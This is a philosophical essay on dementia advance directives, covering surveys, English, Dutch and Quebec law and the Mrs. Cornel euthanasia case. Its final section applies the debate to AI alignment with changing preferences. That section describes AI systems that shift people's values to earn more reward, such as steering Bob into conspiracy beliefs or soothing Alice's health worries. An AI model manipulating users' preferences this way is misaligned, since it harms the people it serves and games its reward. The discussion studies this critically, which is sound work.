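Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, surveyed 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51. Some of them imagined losing substantial mental abilities and then developing a second illness that would be fatal without treatment but that doctors would have a good chance of curing. They said whether they would want the treatment. They then watched a 30-second nature film, meant to suggest the passing of time, and read that they were now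 in their seventies, had Alzheimer's disease and wanted the opposite of what they had chosen. Those who had refused treatment read that they were now generally happy and asking for it. Of this group, 59 percent leaned toward treating their future selves.

These participants had refused treatment only minutes earlier, and many may not have pictured themselves happy. The request to live may also have swayed some of them. This is a reason to doubt refusals that do not mention happiness, although people who discuss a directive with a doctor and sign it have probably thought harder than people filling in an online survey. The other 41 percent stood by their refusal even when they knew they would be happy and would ask to live.

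### Can people foresee life with dementia?

Dresser argues that many people who sign advance directives are wrong about how they will feel. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she draws on research into how people predict their own future feelings, known as affective forecasting. People often overestimate how much an illness or injury will reduce their well-being, and many who become disabled adjust and enjoy life more than non-disabled people expect. She concludes that similar mistakes could distort directives about dementia, even those of well-informed people. In her slides on *Advance Care Planning*, she adds that directives may amount to discrimination against the later self.

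Much of this argument is extrapolated from other conditions. Schöne-Seifert, Uerpmann and colleagues (2015), in *Advance (Meta-)Directives for Contented Dementia Patients?*, point out that people who suddenly need a wheelchair often find new sources of contentment and may change their critical interests, whereas late-stage dementia destroys those interests. That difference matters for deciding whose standards should govern, but it doesn't refute Dresser's claim about feelings, since a patient could be happier than she expected either because she found new things to value or because she forgot what she had lost.

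A direct test would compare how people expect to feel with dementia to how they feel once they have it. The surveys of symptoms suggest that some fear is reasonable, since two in five patients with moderate dementia may be depressed. The ratings give Dresser some indirect support, because if people who see a patient regularly rate her life lower than she does, a healthy person imagining dementia may well make the same mistake.

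Volhard and colleagues tested whether the way people picture dementia affects the treatment they want. They recruited 278 women aged 19 to 89 in and around Bonn. About two-thirds imagined having advanced dementia, and the rest imagined being physically frail but mentally unaffected. All rated how likely they would be to accept treatment in five emergencies, on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 4 (certainly). The women who imagined dementia were about a third of a standard deviation less willing to accept treatment than the others.

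The researchers then showed the dementia group one of two films, each six and a half minutes long and cut from the same documentary about one woman. One film showed tasks she could no longer manage, with relatives describing what she had lost, and the other showed what she could still do. Women who saw the second film were more willing to accept life-saving treatment than those who saw the first, by 0.45 standard deviations overall and 0.54 for antibiotics against pneumonia. Among individual treatments, the difference was significant for antibiotics and for surgery on a dangerous aneurysm, the two most likely to restore physical health, but not for a feeding tube, chemotherapy, or artificial nutrition in a coma.

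This result shows that opinions about antibiotics depend partly on which aspects of dementia people have in mind, but not that the women who saw the positive film made the better choice. Both films were selective, and without a third group that saw no film, it is unclear which one changed people's minds. Volhard and colleagues also do not know whether the effect lasted. They mention an earlier trial in which participants watched a film of a woman with dementia who could not communicate, walk or feed herself, and afterwards more often chose comfort care over treatment to prolong life. A film can therefore shift people's choices in either direction, and anyone who uses one to help people write directives has to decide what a fair picture of dementia includes.

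Even an accurate picture of life with dementia would not change everyone's mind. Schöne-Seifert and colleagues distinguish three likely reasons for refusing treatment in advance: avoiding misery, avoiding being a burden to loved ones, and preserving dignity. They think only the first could rest on a false belief about that life, because the other two concern who a person wants to be and how others see her. That seems right about dignity, since someone like Cantor would object to life with dementia even if he enjoyed it. But the wish not to be a burden involves a prediction that could be wrong, because a patient's children may be glad to look after her.

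The forecasting objection therefore weakens some directives far more than others, and a signature alone does not show which ones. Porteri (2018), in *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, takes signing as proof that the signer wanted a life consistent with her values. But someone may sign only because she expects to be frightened and in pain. Porteri admits that too little is known about how patients with severe dementia feel for signers to take their future feelings into account. Porteri still thinks that ignoring these directives would discriminate against people with dementia, who would lose control over their care because of their diagnosis. Dresser also appeals to discrimination, but on behalf of patients who lose protection because their former selves thought little of disabled lives.

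### How the public judges the conflict

Schöne-Seifert and colleagues asked 735 people in Germany about Mr Meyer, a 78-year-old with late-stage Alzheimer's disease who has pneumonia. The respondents were doctors, nurses, relatives of people with dementia, and people with no experience of it. Mr Meyer has severe problems with language and usually doesn't recognize his family, but he often seems contented and likes playing with modeling clay or a dog. After his diagnosis, he discussed the disease with his doctor and signed a directive refusing antibiotics, among other treatments, if he could no longer reliably recognize his family. He said that keeping him alive would violate his idea of a dignified end, and he reaffirmed the directive twice.

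About 75 percent of people surveyed would follow Mr Meyer's directive and withhold antibiotics when he was contented. The figure rose to 83 percent if he was anxious and depressed, and to 84 percent if he was contented but had foreseen this in his directive and still refused treatment. Adding that statement to the directive thus reduced the share who would treat him by about a third. Since 98.7 percent agreed that directives should generally bind medical staff, most of those who would treat him were making an exception to a principle they accepted.

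Toomey and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when their participants judged the case of a stranger or a close friend:

| | German survey | American experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier refusal | Written, discussed with a doctor and reaffirmed twice | Not described as written |
| Patient now | Often contented, makes no request | Generally happy, asks for treatment |
| Respondents | Doctors, nurses, relatives and others | Adults aged 18 to 51, recruited online |
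| Would treat the patient | 25% | 78% for a stranger, 77% for a friend, 59% for oneself |

The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The patient's request is a plausible candidate, since even Dworkin expected that refusing such a plea would cause outrage. The American participants did not always favor prolonging life. When a stranger had earlier wanted treatment but was now depressed and refused it, 64 percent would withhold the treatment.

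Brian Earp, a philosopher and psychologist who co-wrote the American study, also worked on a 2023 experiment about a patient with dementia who lacked capacity. Toomey and colleagues report that most participants who thought the patient was still her "true self", the person she really is deep down, would follow her present wishes over her earlier instructions. The later American study found a similar link. Asked about a happy stranger who now wanted treatment, 75 percent of participants thought that the stranger's true self persisted, and they were more likely than the others to favor treatment.

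This suggests that many people reject what Toomey (2021), in *How to End Our Stories*, calls Cognitivism, the view that a decision deserves respect if the person's brain was working well enough when she made it. They seem closer to Essentialism, the view that a decision deserves respect if it fits who the person is. But people may also decide what they want to happen and then judge the true self to match. Only 59 percent thought the true self persisted in the unhappy stranger who refused treatment, although the study described the stranger's mental decline in the same way.

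Earlier research on identity also suggests that people's values affect these judgments. *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which can change moral character, were more likely than relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease to see the patient as a different person. Other experiments found that moral improvement seems to threaten identity less than moral decline. Many people might therefore see a kind and cheerful woman like Margo as the same person despite her memory loss, but hesitate to say the same of a patient who had become cruel.

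### What public opinion can settle

Philosophers in this debate often appeal to what most people would say, and surveys can test such claims. In the German survey, 89 percent of respondents thought that Mr Meyer was the same person who had signed the directive, including two-thirds of those who would treat him. This is evidence against the claim that most people hold the two-person view, but it does not refute the view itself, because most people could be wrong about identity.

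Earp and colleagues explain that a finding about what people think supports a recommendation only when combined with a moral premise. For example, a finding that families suffer when a patient's moral character changes supports the search for treatments only if health care ought to reduce that kind of suffering. Few people would dispute that premise, but it is much harder to find an equally uncontroversial one that leads from "most people would treat Margo" to "her doctors should treat her". Whether Margo has a right to refuse treatment does not depend on the majority's sympathy, and the same is true of Mr Meyer and the German majority's support for his directive.

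Public judgments bear more directly on how well surrogates apply substituted judgment, because the American participants were more willing to override a friend's earlier refusal than their own. *A qualitative study of true self judgments, epistemic access, and medical decision-making*, a 2025 follow-up, examined their explanations. People more often relied on a direct sense of who they really were when deciding for themselves, and more often presumed that an expressed wish was authentic when deciding for others.

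Part of this gap may come from the experiment's design. The researchers randomly assigned the stranger's earlier wish, so people of every opinion judged the stranger's refusal. Only people who would refuse treatment themselves judged their own refusal, and they were probably more sympathetic to refusing treatment from the start. If the gap is real, though, a loving daughter may give her mother antibiotics that her mother had refused in advance, even though she would want others to honor the same refusal if it were her own.

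## How law and medical practice treat the conflict

In some places a written refusal of treatment binds both the family and the doctors, so a daughter who would rather give her mother antibiotics may not be free to decide. In others, they only have to take the refusal into account. The force of a directive also depends on what it requests. In her imagined directive, Margo might refuse antibiotics, tell her carers to stop feeding her, or ask a doctor to end her life.

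A refusal of treatment is easier to justify than an instruction to stop spoon-feeding or a request for euthanasia. Doctors normally need consent before they put a needle in someone's arm, so a patient who refuses is only withholding permission, and if she dies, her illness is the cause. Spoon-feeding a patient who opens her mouth involves no such intrusion. Carers who followed an instruction to stop would have to withhold food and drink at every meal until she died a week or two later. Euthanasia requires still more justification because the doctor causes the death. A right to be left alone does not include a right to be killed, so the doctor needs a further reason to act, such as the patient's suffering.

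These distinctions concern what other people do to Margo, but if she would otherwise live five more contented years, she loses those years in all three cases. Someone who thinks, like Hawkins, that an early death would be bad for her has little reason to think it less bad because she died of pneumonia. The distinctions matter more to someone who defends directives as a matter of rights, because a right to refuse treatment is easier to establish than a right to help in dying.

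### Refusals of treatment

Every American state recognizes some form of advance directive. Under the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 1993, a model law that several states adopted, a doctor must follow a patient's instruction or, if he objects on grounds of conscience, help transfer her to someone who will. But in many states, living wills take effect only when the patient is terminally ill or permanently unconscious. Margo might not meet either condition when she first caught pneumonia, although a surrogate she had appointed could still refuse treatment for her.

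Some states also make a directive easy to cancel. Texas lets a patient revoke hers "without regard to the declarant's mental state or competency", and her present desires override it. Rupina has voiced her fear of dying, so she could probably cancel her own directive there. Margo might never say anything that counts as revoking hers. Vermont, by contrast, lets a person authorize her surrogate to refuse treatment even if she later objects, provided that extra safeguards are met when she signs.

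Courts have been more cautious when a conscious patient left no formal instructions. Robert Wendland was conscious but severely brain-damaged after a road accident, and his wife wanted doctors to remove his feeding tube. In 2001 the California Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence either that he would have wanted this or that it was in his best interests. It held that his earlier remarks about not wanting to live that way were not enough. This standard is closer to Dworkin's demand for an actual past decision than to the usual practice of letting surrogates infer what the patient would have decided.

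England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 distinguishes binding refusals from a person's other past wishes. To refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance, she must put the refusal in writing, sign it before a witness, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. If the refusal is valid and covers the situation, it has the same force as a competent patient's refusal when treatment is offered.

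Two exceptions could matter for Margo. A refusal is invalid if the person has done something "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision. Under the act, she can withdraw a refusal only while she has capacity, but the clause about inconsistent conduct does not mention capacity, so a lawyer could argue that her conduct since developing dementia counts. A refusal also does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to think that she did not anticipate a circumstance that would have affected her decision. This exception might cover someone who had pictured dementia only as misery, but not someone who wrote that her refusal should stand even if she was happy. Evidence about how well people foresee life with dementia could therefore affect whether a refusal is binding.

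If there is no binding refusal, doctors in England decide according to the patient's best interests. The Mental Capacity Act requires them to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity, along with the beliefs and values likely to influence her. It does not rank these considerations. A witnessed form may therefore settle the matter, while a long, thoughtful letter that nobody witnessed is only one consideration among several. The formalities help to prove that the person meant what she wrote, but they are a poor measure of how much she had thought about it.

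Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries to respect a person's "rights, will and preferences" when they regulate how she exercises her legal capacity. In a 2014 commentary, the committee that monitors the convention rejected best-interests decisions for adults. It said that if serious efforts to determine what a person wants fail, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences. It also said that the person should choose when her advance directive takes effect and when it ceases to apply, and that this should not depend on a test of mental capacity.

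Margo's will and her preferences may conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed that a person's will consists of her deeply held and fairly stable values, that her preferences are her current inclinations, and that her will should normally prevail. This helps with a brief psychotic episode, after which the old values return. It helps less with dementia, because people can still disagree about whether Margo's will is the one she had when she signed or the one she has now.

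The table applies each rule to Margo's refusal of antibiotics, assuming that the law covers her condition and that she met its formal requirements:

| Rule | What happens if she is contented | Closest philosophical position |
|---|---|---|
| Texas statute | The refusal stands unless she shows that she wants to cancel it | Dworkin's until she objects, then Shiffrin's |
| Vermont's special clause | Her surrogate can refuse even if she objects | Dworkin's |
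| England, binding refusal | It stands unless she failed to foresee her contentment and would have decided differently | Dworkin's, with a check like Franklin-Hall's thought experiment |
| England, best interests | Her old wish counts, but doctors would probably treat her | Franklin-Hall's |
| UN convention, if her will is what she valued when she signed | The refusal probably stands | Dworkin's |
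| UN convention, if her will is what she values now | The refusal probably gives way | Jaworska's or Carter's |

Doctors let some patients with dementia die of pneumonia. Jenny van der Steen and colleagues reported in 2002 on 706 patients with dementia and pneumonia in 61 Dutch nursing homes, where doctors withheld antibiotics from 23 percent. These patients tended to have more severe dementia and pneumonia, and to be eating and drinking less, than patients whose doctors tried to cure them. The doctors seem to have responded largely to how ill the patients were, so the study is weak evidence about what they would do for someone as healthy and cheerful as Margo.

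### Refusing food in advance

Paul Menzel and M. Colette Chandler-Cramer (2014), in *Advance Directives, Dementia, and Withholding Food and Water by Mouth*, argue that people should be able to refuse both food and treatment in advance. A competent person may hasten her death by refusing to eat and drink, even if she is not terminally ill. She may also use a directive to preserve her right to refuse treatment after she loses capacity. They see no good reason why a directive should preserve one right but not the other.

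They think carers should not always follow such a directive, but should weigh how clear and firm the earlier wish was against how much the patient can still enjoy life and want it to continue. As dementia advances, her present interest in surviving weakens, so the directive counts for more. On this view, carers should keep feeding Margo while she paints and enjoys company, but might stop once she barely responds to anything.

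The comparison with treatment is weaker than it looks. A competent person who stops eating has a right not to be force-fed, and she can end her fast whenever she likes. Neither fact implies that others should withhold food from someone who reaches for it. Menzel and Chandler-Cramer could reply that withholding antibiotics also requires other people to carry out a patient's own choice. But many patients with dementia still feel hunger, and few feel a comparable desire for antibiotics.

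Dresser's reply in the same journal issue, *Toward a Humane Death with Dementia*, puts the patient's present experience first, as her earlier work does. By that standard, carers should not withhold food from a patient who enjoys eating, whatever she once wrote, or press it on one who turns her head away. The disagreement is therefore mostly about patients who eat without obvious pleasure or distress. For them, the sliding scale might favor stopping, while Dresser has to ask whether eating still does them any good.

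A Canadian court faced this conflict in the case of Margot Bentley, a former nurse with advanced Alzheimer's disease. In 1991 she had written that she wanted "no nourishment or liquids" if she became severely disabled without a reasonable prospect of recovery. When staff at her nursing home in British Columbia touched a spoon to her lip, she usually opened her mouth. Her family sued to stop the feeding and lost in 2014 and again on appeal in 2015. The trial judge found that by opening her mouth she was consenting to eat.

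Pope and colleagues would deny that this gesture revoked her statement, and the judge may have read too much into it. But if she wanted the food, her carers have a reason to offer it under Dresser's standard, and Shiffrin would add that she exercised her will by accepting it.

Professional advice in the United States also gives priority to the patient as she is now. In a 2019 policy paper, the ethics subcommittee of AMDA, the American society for doctors who work in nursing homes, opposed carrying out directives to stop hand-feeding people with dementia. It recommended comfort feeding, in which carers offer food for as long as the patient accepts it and stop when eating distresses her. Similarly, the official code of practice for England's Mental Capacity Act treats the offer of food and water by mouth as basic care, which nobody can refuse in advance. To be sure of avoiding severe dementia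 by refusing food, a person still has to stop eating while she has capacity, as Jane did.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless a doctor meets the conditions in an act that took effect in 2002. The patient's request must be voluntary and well considered, and her suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement. The act allows a written request to replace a spoken one after a patient loses the ability to express her will. In April 2016 a geriatrician, Marinou Arends, relied on that provision to end the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia.

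Henri Wijsbek and Thomas Nys call the patient Mrs. Cornel in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*. Her mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. She and her husband had been married for more than fifty years and had never spent a night apart. When doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease in 2012, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she was "still passably conscious" and could no longer live at home with her husband. She definitely did not want to enter an institution for people with dementia.

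In January 2015, while her family doctor still considered her competent, she changed the opening to say that she wanted euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". According to Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, the new version also ended by referring to euthanasia "at my request". Over the following year she often said at home that she wanted to die, "but not now". She told her family doctor that she would want euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home, but never asked him to carry it out.

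Read literally, the new wording let her choose when to have euthanasia, but she never chose a time. Wijsbek and Nys explain the wording differently. When she revised the directive, the Dutch medical association still required patients to confirm their request before a doctor acted on it, and a geriatrician had told her so. She had also signed a standard form accepting that a doctor might act on a request about which she "might have changed [her] mind" had she been fully conscious. That clause makes little sense if she wanted euthanasia only while she could still ask for it.

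She entered a nursing home in March 2016. She had spent her career teaching young children, and she handed out tasks to the other residents and became upset when they disobeyed. She hit, bit and scratched staff who intervened. She was calm most mornings, but mainly she was anxious, angry or in despair, and at night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She did not recognize herself in the mirror. On average, she said twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Yet Arends asked her three times whether to help her die, and she never said yes, once answering that this would be going too far.

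After observing Mrs. Cornel for a month, Arends consulted two independent doctors, the care team and the family. They all agreed that she was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her directive had arisen. On the day of the euthanasia, Arends secretly put a sedative in her coffee, then injected another dose. While Arends was injecting the drug meant to put her in a coma, Mrs. Cornel half rose. Wijsbek and Nys write that her son-in-law gently laid her back, while the committee that reviewed the case concluded that her family had helped hold her down.

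### From the review committee to the Supreme Court

The review committee accepted that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably, although one doctor had found her cheerful when he saw her. But it thought her two directives left unclear whether she wanted a written request to replace a spoken one, and that Arends should have erred on the side of caution and should have stopped when Mrs. Cornel moved. A disciplinary board reprimanded Arends, partly because she had not tried to discuss her plan with Mrs. Cornel. An appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning.

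Prosecutors charged Arends with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder, though they asked the court not to punish her. She was the first doctor prosecuted under the act. In 2019 the District Court of The Hague acquitted her. It reasoned that if Mrs. Cornel had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment, her directive would only have announced that she would make a request later. It also held that Arends did not have to ask a patient with such severe dementia to confirm her directive.

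The procurator general then took the case to the Supreme Court to clarify the law, without further consequences for the doctor (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020, *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*). Clarification was needed because the leading opinion among doctors seemed stricter than the act, according to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation*.

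On April 21, 2020, the court upheld the acquittal and, in a separate ruling, quashed the disciplinary warning. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) set out when a doctor may follow such a request:

- The request must specifically ask for euthanasia in a state of advanced dementia in which the patient can no longer express her will. The doctor may interpret its wording in light of other evidence of her intentions.
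- The doctor may not proceed if the patient's words or behavior show that her actual condition differs from the one the request describes.
- She must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Signs of suffering from the dementia itself can be enough, even if she has no other illness.
- There is reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one, and the doctor may give medication beforehand if the patient might behave unpredictably.

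Buijsen adds that, under the ruling, once a patient can no longer form a will of her own, a doctor should not automatically treat what she says as withdrawing her request. Mrs. Cornel's answers to Arends therefore counted as evidence about her condition but did not cancel her directive.

Buijsen criticizes the court for relying on twenty-year-old parliamentary papers and ignoring fundamental rights. European human rights law protects a person's choice about how and when to die, but it also requires states to protect people who cannot make that choice freely and with full understanding. Buijsen accepts that the court's interpretation of the act may be the best one, but thinks the court failed to show this. That criticism seems fair, because Mrs. Cornel understood her choice when she made it in 2015 but no longer did in 2016, and the court needed to explain why the earlier date should count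 when applying the duty to protect her life.

### How far Mrs. Cornel resembled Margo

Mrs. Cornel, like Margo, no longer understood what her directive was about, but unlike Margo she was miserable most of the time. She had earlier rejected such a life, so her old critical interests and her present experiential interests both seemed to favor following the directive. Wijsbek and Nys defend the Supreme Court's decision largely for this reason. The case therefore does not test Dworkin's claim that an old value can override present happiness.

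If the patient did not understand euthanasia well enough for "I want to die" to count as a request, her refusals of Arends's offer were not informed decisions either. Someone could still treat the statement and the refusals differently because a mistaken killing cannot be undone. That is a good reason to wait when a patient has many pleasant days, but a weaker one if waiting prolongs her distress.

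Wijsbek and Nys also consider a contented Margo with a euthanasia directive. They criticize Dworkin for not distinguishing killing from letting die. They argue that no patient has a right to be killed by a doctor, so a doctor who declines to kill Margo does not violate her autonomy, but a doctor who gives her treatment she refused in advance always violates it. So they would let her die of pneumonia, though they admit that a doctor faces a painful dilemma when a contented patient has a euthanasia directive.

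They support this by claiming that experiential interests give a person no reason to go on living unless she has made them part of her critical interests. This is hard to accept. A woman who has had a severe intellectual disability since birth may never have formed a view about what makes her life good. If she loves swimming and being with her sister, those pleasures still seem to be a reason to cure her pneumonia. Margo's directive may outweigh her pleasures, but they are still a reason for her to go on living.

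Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a Dutch doctor could not lawfully kill Margo while she was happy, even with a directive, because she would not be suffering unbearably. A doctor may end her life only if both her past wishes and her present welfare support it, so Dutch law combines part of Dworkin's view with part of Dresser's.

### What Dutch doctors do

*Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the Dutch euthanasia review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie), records 10,341 reports of euthanasia that year. Dementia was the basis for 499 of them, and 492 of those patients still had the capacity to request euthanasia. The committees judged 11 cases of advanced dementia in 2025, including four that doctors had reported in 2024.

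About 1.4 percent of the dementia cases reported in 2025 relied on a written request from a patient who had lost capacity. Buijsen gives 14 out of 947 for 2012 to 2019, or about 1.5 percent. More people with dementia are receiving euthanasia, but there is no sign in these figures that the Supreme Court's ruling made doctors more willing to act on directives alone.

The review committees also require the doctor to establish that the patient is actually suffering, not just that she is in the state her directive describes. In one case they approved, a woman in her sixties had written her request six years before her death. She wandered the corridors of a closed ward, crying out in despair, and no medication or other help made her comfortable. A doctor visited her six times in two months and found nothing in her behavior that weighed against euthanasia. He came from a specialist euthanasia center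 because her regular doctor was unwilling to end the life of a patient without capacity.

That reluctance is common. In a survey published in 2011, Marike de Boer and colleagues found that Dutch nursing-home doctors did not carry out the euthanasia directives of people with advanced dementia, and that they considered communication with the patient essential. Eva Bolt and colleagues reported in 2015 that only about three in ten Dutch doctors could conceive of performing euthanasia in advanced dementia based on a directive. In 2017 more than 200 doctors signed a newspaper advertisement against secretly ending the lives of defenseless patients. The review committees' figures cover only cases in which a doctor performed euthanasia, so they do not show how many directives doctors declined to follow.

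### Quebec's advance requests

Quebec began accepting advance requests for medical aid in dying on October 30, 2024. Éducaloi, a legal information organization, explains that people must keep these requests separate from directives about treatment, because a request asks for medication that ends life, while a directive accepts or refuses care that prolongs it.

Under Quebec's end-of-life care act, a person can make an advance request only after she has developed a serious and incurable illness that leads to incapacity, so a healthy person who fears dementia cannot make one. With a professional's help, the patient describes in detail the signs of illness that will later count as her consent. A professional must be able to observe these signs, so "when I no longer recognize my children" might qualify, but "when I have lost my dignity" would not. She may also name a trusted person to tell her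 carers when the signs appear.

For her to qualify, the signs must recur, her decline must be advanced and irreversible, and two professionals must have reason to believe that she is suffering unbearably and that nothing tolerable would relieve her. The professional who helps her make the request must tell her this in advance. A patient like Mrs Black, who stopped recognizing her children but enjoyed their visits, would therefore probably not qualify. Quebec's rule is close to the Dutch one in this respect.

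Doctors who act on these requests still break Canadian criminal law, according to Health Canada's *Question Period Note* (June 2026), though Quebec's prosecution service has said it does not intend to charge those who follow the provincial act. Health Canada believes that Quebec's registry holds more than 1,600 advance requests, and mentions reports that doctors have carried out at least one. By comparison, 6,268 people in Quebec received medical aid in dying in the year to March 2025, according to the Commission sur les soins de fin de vie's *Rapport annuel d’activités 2024-2025*.

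Quebec and federal law also address patients who seem to refuse aid in dying at the last moment. In Quebec, a patient at the end of life who asks to receive aid in dying soon can agree in writing to receive it even if she loses capacity first. If she loses capacity and then refuses, the act forbids anyone to disregard her refusal "in any manner". Canada's Criminal Code has a similar rule for patients who have arranged a date. The doctor must stop if the patient shows refusal or resistance by words, sounds or gestures, but involuntary responses to contact do not count.

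Under these rules, a patient can veto her death whether or not she is competent, as Shiffrin's view would suggest. The rules might not have saved Mrs. Cornel, since Arends took her movement for a reflex and an anesthetist later agreed. The Dutch Supreme Court also permits doctors to sedate a patient to manage unpredictable behavior. Sedation may well make a frightened patient better off, but it can also stop her from using the veto by preventing the only objection she is still able to make.

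## Which wishes an AI caring for humanity should follow

Suppose that AI systems one day run the farms, the hospitals and most of the government, and that people are happy to let them. People have good food, games, friends and few worries. Their great-grandparents, who prized achievement and self-rule, would have called this a life for pets. The AI could keep providing this life or push people back toward the old ideals. If Margo's earlier values should govern her care, as Dworkin argued, it might seem that humanity's earlier values should also govern an AI's care for humanity.

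AI researchers have made parts of this comparison. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve, and think their model would extend easily to a whole society. In one of their examples, which resembles an advance directive, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that bioethicists use capacity to separate autonomous preferences from those caused by coercion or illness.

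Applying the whole debate about Margo to a contented humanity goes further than these examples. Dworkin, Jaworska and Hawkins wrote about patients, so the conclusions about AI that their views seem to support are extrapolations.

### A model of changing preferences

Designers often use a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, to train an AI to act in ways that earn a high total. The standard model has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and one reward function that never changes.

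Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change with a person's mental state, θ. They write the reward as R_θ(s, a, s′), the value that a person in state θ places on taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Her mental state covers anything that affects her judgments, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can alter θ as well as the situation. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy, or plan of action, is best by every set of values the person could come to have.

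In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. By his original values, each showing is worth minus 100 points. After the first, he becomes a believer and rates each further showing at plus 100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them has a total of minus 100 after the first showing, zero after the second and more than zero from the third. It therefore converts him, although he never wanted this.

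Something similar could happen to Alice if an AI were trained to maximize her future satisfaction. It might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied and endorse what the AI had done, but her earlier self might have found the outcome horrifying.

### Eight rules and one choice

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with someone whose preferences change. A small example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Suppose people start out valuing achievement and self-rule, and would keep those values if there were no AI. Under a hands-off policy, the AI leaves their wants alone. Under an easing policy, it spends the first decade shifting their wants toward ease. Each decade gets these scores:

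| Policy | By the old values | By the new values |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | 7 | 4 |
| Easing | 2 | 9 |

The easing policy looks better if we compare the 9 that people will give it with the 7 that they would otherwise give their lives. It looks much worse if we ask people before they change. Each of the eight rules settles this in its own way:

| Rule | Whose values count | Policy it picks | Main weakness |
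|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those people have in each decade | Hands-off for up to three decades, easing for four or more | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those people have at the end | Easing | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | Those people have at the start | Hands-off | Can lock in old values |
| Natural shifts reward | Those people would have had without the AI | Hands-off | Gives up on helping people improve their values |
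| Constrained real-time reward | Those people have in each decade, but the AI may not alter how values develop | Hands-off | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those people have now, looking only at the present step | Hands-off | Overlooks later costs |
| Privileged reward | Those the designers consider correct | Hands-off if they choose the old values, easing if they choose the new | Someone has to decide which values are correct |
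| ParetoUD | All the values people could come to have | Hands-off | Often permits only inaction |

Which policy the real-time rule favors depends on how many decades it counts, because easing scores low at first. In the first decade people still have their old values and score the easing policy at 2, but they score it at 9 in each later decade. Over three decades it totals 20, against 21 for the hands-off policy, and over four decades it totals 29, against 28. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with one possible, irreversible change of values. If life after the change scores higher on average than the best life without it, the real-time rule will favor the change once the AI plans far enough ahead.

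Having an AI plan only a short way ahead does not reliably solve the problem. For example, such an AI would keep serving clickbait, which users rate highly at first but which later leaves them disillusioned. Likewise, if people's first experience of an easy life were delightful even by their old values, the AI would start them on that life.

ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, is the paper's own proposal. A policy passes only if it is at least as good as having no AI by every set of values people could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that it cannot improve by some values without making it worse by others. If the hands-off policy amounts to having no AI, easing fails because it scores 2 by the old values, while the hands-off policy scores 7.

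Five of the eight rules always pick the hands-off policy with these scores. The real-time rule also picks it over three decades or less, and the privileged rule picks it if the designers choose the old values. But the hands-off policy does so well partly because the example is simple. Following people's initial values can make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there. An AI that follows humanity's old love of achievement might similarly keep pushing people through careers they come to hate.

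They conclude that each of the eight rules either allows influence people would not want or is too cautious to be useful. They remain fairly hopeful, because people often help friends and relatives acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### When people are already content

In the example, the AI had not yet changed anyone, but the people in the opening case are already content, like Margo, and this reverses several of the answers. Suppose the AI can either maintain their easy life, which still scores 9 by the new values and 2 by the old, or revive their ambition, for a life that scores 4 by the new values and 7 by the old.

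The initial-reward rule now favors ease, because people start with the new values. The myopic rule also favors ease, by 9 to 4. People would rate an easy life 9 and, after their ambition returned, an ambitious life 7, so the final-reward rule favors ease too. The real-time rule gives the same result over any number of decades. The initial-reward rule therefore protects achievement if the AI arrives early and ease if it arrives late, and the AI's arrival time is a poor basis for deciding which ideals deserve protection.

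The rules that refer to life without the AI become hard to apply if people depend on it for food and medicine. Its absence might then be a disaster that scores 1 by either set of values. Both policies would pass ParetoUD's test, and neither is better by both sets of values, so the rule doesn't settle which to follow. People who suddenly had to fend for themselves might also become self-reliant again. In that case the natural-shifts rule would use the old values and favor reviving ambition, for the odd reason that a catastrophe would have revived it anyway. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that "inaction" is difficult to define in practice.

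The model also leaves out much of what the dementia debate is about. A score of 9 could reflect a conviction about how to live or mere pleasure, so it does not separate critical from experiential interests. The move from old values to new could be a considered change of mind, a loss like Margo's, or the result of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story in an example can change our intuitions about it while the mathematics stays the same. If the AI in Bob's case were teaching him to appreciate something worthwhile, many people would approve, even though the numbers would be identical. We therefore need to know why people's preferences changed as well as how.

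### Noise, influence and changes of mind

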